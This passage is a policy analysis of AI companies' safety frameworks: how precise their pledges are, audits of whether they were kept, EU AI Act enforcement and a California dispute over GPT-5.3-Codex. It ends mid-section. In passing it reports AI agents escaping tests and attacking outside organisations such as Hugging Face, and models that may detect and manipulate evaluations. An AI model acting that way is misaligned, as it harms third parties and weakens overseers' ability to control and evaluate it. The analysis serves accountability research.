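At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. The officer's duties also include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation". Employees can at least see from this who interprets the policy, which few company pledges specify.

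If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must both approve the risk report. Outside reviewers approved by the trust must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask for a review at any time. The reviewers publish their comments but can't veto a model.

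Anthropic still partly controls when outside review becomes compulsory, because it decides whether a model is highly capable. Any one of four parties (the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust) can decide that a report is heavily redacted. This is a useful way to handle an open-ended term, because the company can't apply the narrow reading unless all four accept it.

At OpenAI, a staff advisory group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. This advice depends on staff who have the time and standing to give it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The framework's wording was the same before and after, so comparing the texts would not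 have shown whether the team had changed.

Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels and a stricter security standard but finds the governance section thin, with decisions still resting mostly on internal judgment. On its website, the company commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves it free to decide whether to seek an outside opinion unless the law requires one.

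### How the text may change

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all revise their safety frameworks, which is sensible when the science moves fast. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind has published four since May 2024. OpenAI has published two, and in August 2026 it promised to "evolve" the second.

Revising a framework often can be better for accountability than keeping an old text that nobody follows. Anthropic's board approves changes in consultation with the trust, and the company publishes each new version with a list of differences. But it may publish on the day the change takes effect, so outsiders have no chance to object first. A revision can also come just as a threshold begins to matter. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the set of protections for its more dangerous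 models, to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not depend on a few employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would have reached the same view if the old wording had been easy to meet.

The simplest remedy would be for a company to promise that any change that loosens a safeguard takes effect 60 days after publication and does not apply to models already in testing. The company could still correct mistakes and would lose only the ability to time corrections for its own convenience.

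### Six weeks, 14 days and 35 seconds

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced measures with specific numbers. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by "at least six weeks", from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. This is meant as a small first step against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

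| Number | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | The shortest possible delay | How good security and alignment must be before training starts |
| 14 days | The length of the wait | Which models "advance the frontier", and which research counts |
| 35 seconds | The time from a decision to a stop | How long people take to decide |

The six-week figure was more a report of a decision already made than a promise. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. "Satisfied" is as open to interpretation as any term in the policy. The word "delayed" was also a choice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) used "paused" in its headline, while Amodei's essay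 calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These are consistent if "pausing" in the essay means stopping the whole field, but a reader who knew the history of Anthropic's pause promise might well have been confused.

The 14-day wait begins "after training". On a literal reading, the company could use an unfinished version of the model for research before then, though that would defeat the purpose of the wait. The wait applies to research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models, but much AI research improves both capability and safety. A team that used the new model to find errors in training data could describe its work as capability research or as safety research.

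OpenAI's 35 seconds are the last step of a longer process. In August the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to show that the alert was false, and if they could not, they were "expected to pause the activity". If those times still apply, a case that used all of them would take 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 percent of the total. The rule for the second 30 minutes got less attention but is better drafted, because it specifies what staff should do when they don't know whether an alert is false. Its "expected to" could easily be strengthened to "must".

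Precision did not make any of these measures more binding. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and the company's actions "steps which we hope to formalize over time". The measures appeared in an essay, not in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic could drop them without a board vote or an entry in its list of changes. The public also cannot easily check the numbers, because companies normally keep their training schedules and internal use of models secret. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could check them, if their access extends that far.

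Because the measures were stated in numbers, people could argue about whether they were enough, using comparisons that a promise to proceed "at an appropriate pace" would not have allowed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that there might be six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and a decisive level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 84 days, which Häggström found inadequate almost beyond words. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters comparison of the 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, which would total 360 to 540 days over six generations. Amodei compared the six-week training delay with the narrow gap between American companies and called it very substantial.

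### Early precision and false confidence

Anthropic's experience supports the argument that a precise threshold written early will often be wrong. Its first policy required stronger protections once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that this level of ability did not justify those protections, and made it a "checkpoint" that calls for more testing instead. It had picked the threshold when it understood the danger poorly, to have some line at all. If the original rule had been law, the company might have spent heavily on the wrong protections.

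That is a real drawback, but the company stood to gain from its own scientific conclusion, as developers usually do when they find that a limit was too strict. Evidence that a threshold was too low is more convincing when it comes from someone who doesn't gain by raising it, or when the company tightens other thresholds in the same revision. Anthropic did add a threshold for automated AI research at the same time.

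The opposite complaint is that the frameworks claim more confidence than the science allows. A table that matches capability levels to safeguards looks like an engineering standard, so readers may assume that someone can measure a model's level. The sixfold buffer gave that impression. OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, and Anthropic warns that advanced models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests. A company could follow such a framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model that its own documents describe as safe.

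These complaints seem to call for opposite remedies, vaguer thresholds for one and more modest ones for the other, but both concern the measurement of danger. Neither is an objection to a precise response. A drafter can admit that the test is uncertain and still fix what the company must do about the uncertainty, as in this invented clause:

> If the developer cannot rule out within 14 days that a model has crossed a threshold, it will treat the model as having crossed it. It will then stop training the model until an outside reviewer confirms in writing that the required safeguards work. No later change to this policy will apply to that model.

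What counts as "rule out" and "work" is still unsettled, and better science will improve the answers. Until then, the developer bears the consequences of not knowing, and it is the party best able to find out. A company would probably object that the reviewer might take months while its competitors carried on. It could reasonably ask for a deadline on the review, but it would have a weaker case for asking to be the reviewer.

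## Checking how precise a pledge is and whether it was kept

Checking a pledge takes two tests, one of its wording and one of the company's conduct. Counting only broken promises favors vague pledges, because Anthropic could miss a deadline it had set for its evaluations, while a company that promises only to test "regularly" has no deadline to miss. Grading only the wording allows a company to do well by writing precise promises and ignoring them.

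xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trouble with both in the summer of 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, although it had committed to share evaluation results. The draft of its safety framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests, and the final version, published in August, left the thresholds out. A draft isn't a promise, so xAI broke nothing by changing it, but outsiders lost the only line they could have held the company to.

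### Grading the wording

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out a way to grade companies' frameworks. Only four companies had published one at the time. Graders give each framework a mark from A to F on seven criteria, guided by 21 more detailed indicators. The criteria cover whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check.

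Precision is graded under a criterion called transparency. A framework loses marks if two people could read it and understand the company's promises differently. Another criterion, feasibility, covers how hard the promises are to keep, so a company can't earn top marks with a very clear promise it has no means of keeping.

Alaga and colleagues did not grade any real frameworks. They suggested that others do so through expert surveys, audits with access to confidential material, or Delphi studies, in which experts grade a framework, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them and grade again. They warned that graders would be inconsistent, especially in the middle of the scale, where a framework gets a C if it satisfies the "core aspects" of a criterion and a D if it "partially satisfies" it.

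They also advised against a single overall grade, since a framework could get an A for everything except effectiveness. For anyone who needs one number, they suggested multiplying the scores for the three groups of criteria. A framework that scores 90% for adherence, 90% for outside checks and 10% for effectiveness has an average of 63%, but the product of its scores is 8%.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist, which is used to give the company a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 means that the framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% means that it gives sparse details, and 50% means that it gives decent information with important gaps. The total is a weighted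 average. The criteria carry different weights within four groups (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk), and each group counts for a quarter of the total.

| Company | Overall score | Policy on pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% |
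| xAI | 16% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% |

The median score is 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on each subject would score 54%, so much of the gap comes from promises that at least one company has already made. The benchmark is deliberately demanding. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have replaced the versions in the table.

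An overall score of 18% reflects both subjects that the company described vaguely and subjects that it never mentioned, so it doesn't measure how precise the framework's wording is. The scores on single criteria are more useful for judging wording. Amazon got 90% for describing its security measures, because it named the encryption standards it uses. No company got more than 10% for setting a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a promise that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them will succeed.

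Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing pauses, and executives usually have the final decision. The four highest-scoring companies got only half marks. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level, but not to withdraw a model already in use. In the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic promised to pause training but was less firm about models it had already released. Meta promised to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so the promise might not apply if a rival's model could already do the same thing.

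Repeated grading can also show when a text gets looser. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with "we may notify". Google DeepMind wrote in its second framework that its safety case for a model "will be updated" through further testing, but in its third that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". Neither company explained these changes, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether practice had weakened along with the wording.

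### One clause, two graders

xAI's clause on shutting down a dangerous model is a good test of the method. The company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". The checklist for this criterion asks for three things:

- a commitment to pause development or deployment if the company can't show that its safeguards are good enough;
- a process for pausing before the risk becomes unacceptable;
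- a process for withdrawing a model that is already in use.

A strict grader would point out that "may" commits xAI to nothing. The clause also applies only once the risks are "material", which could be too late, and it doesn't describe how a shutdown would work. This grader might give it 10%, the score for a subject that a company barely acknowledges.

A generous grader would reply that few companies mention shutting down a live system. xAI's pledge names a drastic action and a condition for taking it, and unlike OpenAI's, it covers models in use. This grader might give xAI's pledge 50%.

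Stelling and colleagues called xAI's commitment "heavily hedged" but gave it 50%, the same score as OpenAI's much firmer sentence. They also write that discretionary language scores lower than a firm commitment, so a strict grader could fairly argue that xAI's score should be lower. They publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge how particular clauses were scored.

The disagreement hardly affects the total score. The pause criterion counts for 20% of a subgroup that makes up 65% of its group, and that group is a quarter of the total, so the criterion's weight is 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25, or 3.25%. Cutting xAI's score on it from 50% to 10% would lower the company's overall result by 1.3 points, from 16% to just under 15%. But a reader who wants to know whether xAI has promised to stop needs to look at the clause, and the two graders disagree widely about it.

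A consistent difference in how generously teams score would matter more. The steps on the scale are between 10 and 25 points wide, so a team that scored every criterion one step higher would raise the median from 18% to at least 28% for the same texts. The order of the companies would probably stay the same, as would the finding that a text got looser between two versions, so these are better evidence than the percentages.

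### Counting how often readers disagree

A grade reflects one team's opinion of how clear a clause is. A more direct measure is to give the clause to many readers and count how often they disagree, as He and colleagues did in 2025 with a panel of language models. All the models saw the same conversation, so they could not have disagreed because one had found a document that another missed.

Suppose a negotiator tests an invented promise to publish a safety report "for every major public release" in this way. Ten readers each decide whether the promise applies in three situations, and might answer like this:

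| Situation | Readers who think a report is due | Pairs of readers who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The company launches a model and advertises it | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| Anyone can use the model free, but the company labels it a test version | 6 of 10 | 53% |
| The company gives access to 200 invited testers | 2 of 10 | 36% |

Ten readers make 45 possible pairs. When six answer yes and four answer no, 6 × 4 = 24 pairs (53%) disagree, close to the maximum of 25 in a five-five split. The launch causes no trouble, so the negotiator can focus on the test version. If the promise covered "every model that people outside the company can use without an invitation", all ten readers should give the same answer in each of the three situations.

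The result depends on who picks the situations, because any pledge looks precise if the cases are easy. Similar readers, such as language models trained on much the same text, may also agree because they read alike, even when the pledge is unclear. It would help to ask half the panel to argue as the company's lawyers and half as its critics. If even those arguing as lawyers can't find a way out of the pledge, it is probably clear.

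### What sixteen companies did about their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the fullest public check of whether companies kept a pledge. Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford audited all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments. None of the eight commitments specifies what would count as keeping it, so the researchers picked out 30 phrases, wrote a yes-or-no test for each, and applied the tests to every company.

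The researchers read company documents, used an AI search engine to find more, and counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase required, and no point if the researchers found no such evidence, whatever the reason.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Nine others scored between 37% and 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it signed in July 2024, a year after the first group and only five months before the cut-off.

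The top six companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. The scoring partly explains this, because membership helped a company earn two of the 30 points, both for sharing information. Those two points add up to 7 percentage points, but members outscored the rest by 34, so most of the difference must have another cause. The members may have more staff to write reports.

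| Commitment | Number of tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and sound | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
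| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The highest and lowest averages both need careful interpretation. Half the companies got full scores for marking images and sound because their main models didn't produce any. Inflection scored 37% overall, but would have scored 27% without those four tests. The researchers didn't give full scores on the same basis for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Some signatories largely don't develop models and so have little to protect, but they still lost points for lack of evidence. The paper also gives the average for weights as 17% in some places and a different figure in others, because Palantir gets zero for this commitment in the text and a full score in the detailed table.

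A low score on model weight security may not mean that the security is poor. The companies had not promised to publish details of it, and a company has good reason not to describe how it watches for disloyal employees. The researchers accept this but reply that at least one company published enough to pass each of the three tests. That is a reasonable argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that the companies with a zero left their models unprotected.

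The companies sometimes claimed credit that the researchers would not grant. Meta counted its published material about its models as information-sharing, but the researchers interpreted "sharing" differently and reserved those points for information that goes beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited the rewards it pays to people who find security flaws, but did not specify that they covered its AI systems. It could settle that question with a one-sentence clarification.

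Two researchers scored every item separately before the team discussed their differences. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, which the paper calls substantial. But two people awarding points at random to 53% of the items would have agreed about half the time, so the actual rate is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the disagreements to both the wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents, but the agreement rate doesn't show how much each contributed. A panel that judged fixed situations could separate the effect of the wording from that of the documents.

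### Did the vague promises score worse?

The researchers single out the commitment on societal risks as the clearest example of vagueness. In it, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Its average score of 55% is slightly above the overall average, so on this evidence vague promises did not score worse.

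The pledges could not be scored until the researchers made them more precise. For "advancing AI safety research", they decided that producing research or tools was enough, and 12 of the 16 companies passed. For "empowering trust and safety teams", they required a named team with enough resources and authority, and only two passed. Both phrases come from the same sentence. The results could easily have been reversed with a stricter test of research and a looser test of empowerment.

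No company scored any points on another vague promise, to help citizens understand AI. The researchers wanted a lasting programme that covered the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Anthropic had asked a thousand Americans to help draft principles for a model, but this did not count because it collected opinions and didn't teach people about AI. Taking "understand" to require teaching is sensible, but Anthropic could not have known in 2023 that the researchers would read it that way.

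When scoring the commitment on societal risks, the researchers generally gave companies the benefit of the doubt. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers acknowledge this conflict and ask whether such high-level commitments mean anything.

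Some of the lowest scores went to fairly specific promises, such as having a programme to detect insider threats, for which the paper's text credits only Anthropic. Most people would know roughly what to look for but would have to look inside the company. Low scores in this audit are therefore better evidence of what companies kept private than of how clearly the White House wrote the promises.

Companies could make later audits easier by publishing how they interpret their pledges. Anthropic, for example, has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done to meet each one. Critics can see from the page what the company thinks each promise requires, which makes it harder for the company to adopt a narrower meaning later, though the page doesn't prove that the company has kept its promises.

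### Google's "experimental" model

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental", and described it as its most intelligent model. Subscribers and developers could use it immediately, and anyone with the free Gemini app could use it within days. Google didn't publish a model card with the release. It published a short one on 16 April and a longer one, with more about dangerous capabilities, on 28 April. The model became "generally available", Google's term for a finished product, on 17 June.

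In the White House commitments of 2023, Google promised to publish reports that included safety evaluations for "all new significant model public releases within scope". At the Seoul summit in 2024, it promised to be publicly transparent about how it assesses and manages severe risks, except where the information was dangerous or commercially sensitive.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the technology news site TechCrunch in early April that an experimental release is a limited way to get feedback before the real launch. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. One practical reason to wait is that a model may change during a trial, so a report on the trial version would soon be out of date. Google could also argue that an experiment is not a "significant" release.

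Critics answered that a model is public once the public can use it. Someone seeking help with a cyberattack gets the same answers whatever the label. TechCrunch also pointed out that Google had published no card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available, so the "experimental" label could not explain every missing report. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

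The dates show how much depended on one word. If a report was due on the day of release, Google was either late or early:

| Day that counts as the release | Short card, 16 April | Longer card, 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March, first public access | 22 days late | 34 days late |
| 17 June, general availability | 62 days early | 50 days early |

The critics have the better reading of the White House text. It refers to "public releases", and a free app that anyone can download is public in the ordinary sense. The word "significant" doesn't help Google much, since Google was promoting the model as its best. But the text sets no deadline, so Google could still say that a report three weeks later kept the promise. Google's position is stronger under the Seoul text, which also sets no deadline and doesn't clearly require a separate report for each model.

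The audit's method would not have settled whether Google kept this promise, because it checks only whether a company publicly reports its safety evaluations, not when. If the researchers had looked only at Gemini 2.5 Pro, they would have failed Google on 1 April and passed it on 1 May.

The open letter proposed a better remedy. It asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to a timetable for publishing its safety reports. Google could do both and still call its early releases experimental.

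### Assessors inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, some outsiders have been able to see more than a public audit covers. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within a scope agreed with the company.

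When there is no public evidence that a company has acted on a pledge, these assessors can find out whether it has. They could check whether an insider-threat programme exists, who can copy the model weights, and what day staff began using a new model. If they had been inside Google in March 2025, they could have checked which safety tests were complete when Gemini 2.5 Pro went public.

They can also judge quality, which can't be done from published frameworks alone. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company could satisfy their criteria with thresholds set too high to catch anything, and that only internal documents and test data would reveal this. The signatories of the Joint Commitment must hire auditors by the end of December, and those auditors could do similar work if the companies show them as much information.

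Giving an outside reviewer access doesn't settle what the words in a pledge mean. METR might report that Anthropic's argument for a model's safety is weak, and Anthropic might reply that the argument is "strong" in the sense its policy intended. The public would still learn how the company interprets the word when it has a model to release. With several such reports, outsiders could see whether that interpretation changes when a deadline is close.

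The companies keep some control over what the assessors publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements are still an improvement on the frameworks of 2025, in which Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

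The comparison with bank examiners is generous to the companies, because an examiner has legal powers and a bank can't send one away for asking awkward questions. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and Alaga and colleagues warned that such an audit depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Assessors may hesitate to publish a harsh finding if they could lose their access as a result. The agreed scope at OpenAI matters too, because an assessor who may study a model's behaviour but not the company's decisions can't report whether executives ignored a warning.

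Redactions and delays are easier to manage. An assessor could state in each report how much the company removed and whether the missing passages would change the conclusion. A two-month delay may be harmless for a report on last year's security, but it would make a warning about a model the company is about to release arrive too late. The agreements could set a maximum delay and let the assessor announce that a report exists as soon as it is finished.

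## Enforcing a text whose meaning is disputed

An outside assessor can report that a company has interpreted its promise narrowly, but only a regulator or a court can penalize the company for it. In the EU, the AI Office has had this power over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from them, restrict or recall their models, and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales. Its first major case depends on whether the AI Act applies to the conduct at all.

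### The EU's first test

The case concerns tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

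Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Nobody has yet found that either company broke the Act.

The difficulty is an exemption. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the EU, which means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Lawyers can use these and two other passages to support either side:

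| Wording in the Act | Argument that the Act doesn't apply | Argument that it does |
|---|---|---|
| The exemption covers testing "prior to" release | The companies had not yet released the models they were testing | An agent that attacks another company's systems has left the test |
| Placing on the market requires commercial supply | Nobody supplied the escaped agents to anyone | The escape had effects on the EU market |
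| "Testing in real world conditions" is not exempt | The Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory | The agents did act on real systems |
| Developers must assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" | The duty starts only when a model is on the market | The word "development" would add little if the duty started at release |

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him and an unnamed Commission official, who replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

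Comparing an escaped AI model to a virus leaked from a laboratory explains why somebody should be responsible, but it doesn't fit the Act's wording well. A laboratory that leaks a virus has not put it on the market, and laws on laboratories usually deal with such leaks. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, similarly describes the Act as product legislation built around the moment when a product reaches the market. If an accidental escape counted as reaching the market, a company could release a model without deciding to.

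A better argument relies on the duty to assess risks. The Commission told Soares that this duty applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its first large training run. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a developer later builds on that run as the same model. If an escaped agent used a new version of a model sold in Europe, the company already had duties for that model and may have neglected them. Bloomberg's sources described this kind of case, a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

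The argument is weaker if the company has never sold any version of the model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. Andrš argues that models kept in-house may still fall under the Act. A recital offers some support, because it exempts developers from these duties when they use a model for "purely internal processes that are not essential" to a product or service and nobody's rights are affected. A research model that helps to build the next commercial one might be essential in this sense. But recitals aren't binding, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release.

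The Commission's two positions also conflict. If the duties run from the first day of training, a company that tests a dangerous model carelessly breaks the Act even if nothing escapes. The unnamed official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in that situation. A company deciding how much to spend on securing its test environment can't tell from these statements whether spending too little would itself break the law, or would do so only if something escaped.

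There is no sign that the legislators left this gap on purpose. According to Scannell, the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests, which would make the gap an oversight rather than a compromise. The requests for information have a clearer legal basis than a fine would, because both companies already sell general-purpose models in the EU and the AI Office may ask how they manage those models' risks. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report under the Act about an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with the software library RubyGems. The Commission must already have decided that the Act covers at least some events during testing if it treats that report as compulsory.

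### Making a company's own words binding

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026, instead requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

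The legislature listed the subjects that a framework must cover and let each company supply the content, so it didn't have to decide what a dangerous model is or which safeguard is good enough. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, says "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that companies must then follow through. A company can loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

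New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model for developers above the same revenue limit. They must publish a framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Penalties in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

If a sentence in one of these frameworks is unclear, somebody has to decide whether the company or the public gets the benefit of the doubt.

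### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

That problem arose five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level.

The disputed clause is in a table. For each level of danger, one column of the table describes the risk and the next lists the safeguards. The entries for High cybersecurity capability that matter here are these:

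| Column | What the framework says |
|---|---|
| Risk | Attackers could automate and scale up cyberattacks |
| Risk | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model could get around OpenAI's own controls |
| Safeguard | Protections against misuse, for external deployment |
| Safeguard | Protections against misalignment, "for large-scale internal deployment" |

Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction. Protections against misalignment are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

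The Midas Project reads the safeguard column literally, so that a model with High cybersecurity capability needs protections against misalignment before the company's staff use it on a large scale. The column contains no exception for models that lack autonomy. OpenAI reads the condition in the risk column as applying to the safeguard too. In its view, the protections exist to deal with a model that could escape control, which a model can do only if it also has long-range autonomy.

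OpenAI set out its reading in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. It wrote there that it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it would clarify the intended meaning in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

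Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that, even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The Midas Project has the better reading of the safeguard column taken alone. But OpenAI has a fair argument from the whole document, because the only risk in that row that calls for protection against misalignment is the one that mentions autonomy. A second table in the framework also supports OpenAI. It lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a possible response to long-range autonomy when a model also has High capability in some area, so the drafters had considered the combination. OpenAI could also point out that the column's heading labels its entries "guidelines", though OpenAI elsewhere describes robust safeguards at the High level as required.

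But OpenAI's reading doesn't settle the case in its favour, because the company then has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The system card admits that OpenAI had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. The other evidence in the card is mixed:

- The model passed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
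- A US government test centre found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work.
- The security company Irregular tested it on a set of longer attack scenarios, and it solved none.

OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It also couldn't clearly rule out long-range autonomy, but in that case it took the lack of proof as a reason not to require the safeguards. A framework that requires precaution for one uncertain capability should at least explain why another doesn't need it.

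OpenAI also conceded most of the facts a court would need. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project's reading is right and the internal use was "large-scale", it is hard to see how OpenAI complied.

No outcome had been made public by early December 2026. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute with a one-sentence amendment to its framework the day before the launch, which SB 53 would have allowed. If a company can instead explain on launch day what its framework meant, the duty to follow that framework loses much of its value.

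In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, based on a clearer text. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the new legal requirements. In it, the company promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI then published no tiers for three releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again replied that it was confident in its compliance, and noted that it had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework. Those tests don't address the objection, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control.

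Anyone can check whether the safety reports include the tiers, so this allegation doesn't depend on what the drafters meant. The size of the penalty is less certain. The maximum would be $3 million if each of the three releases counts as a violation, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers does, and OpenAI could easily afford either.

### Suing over the claim instead of the conduct

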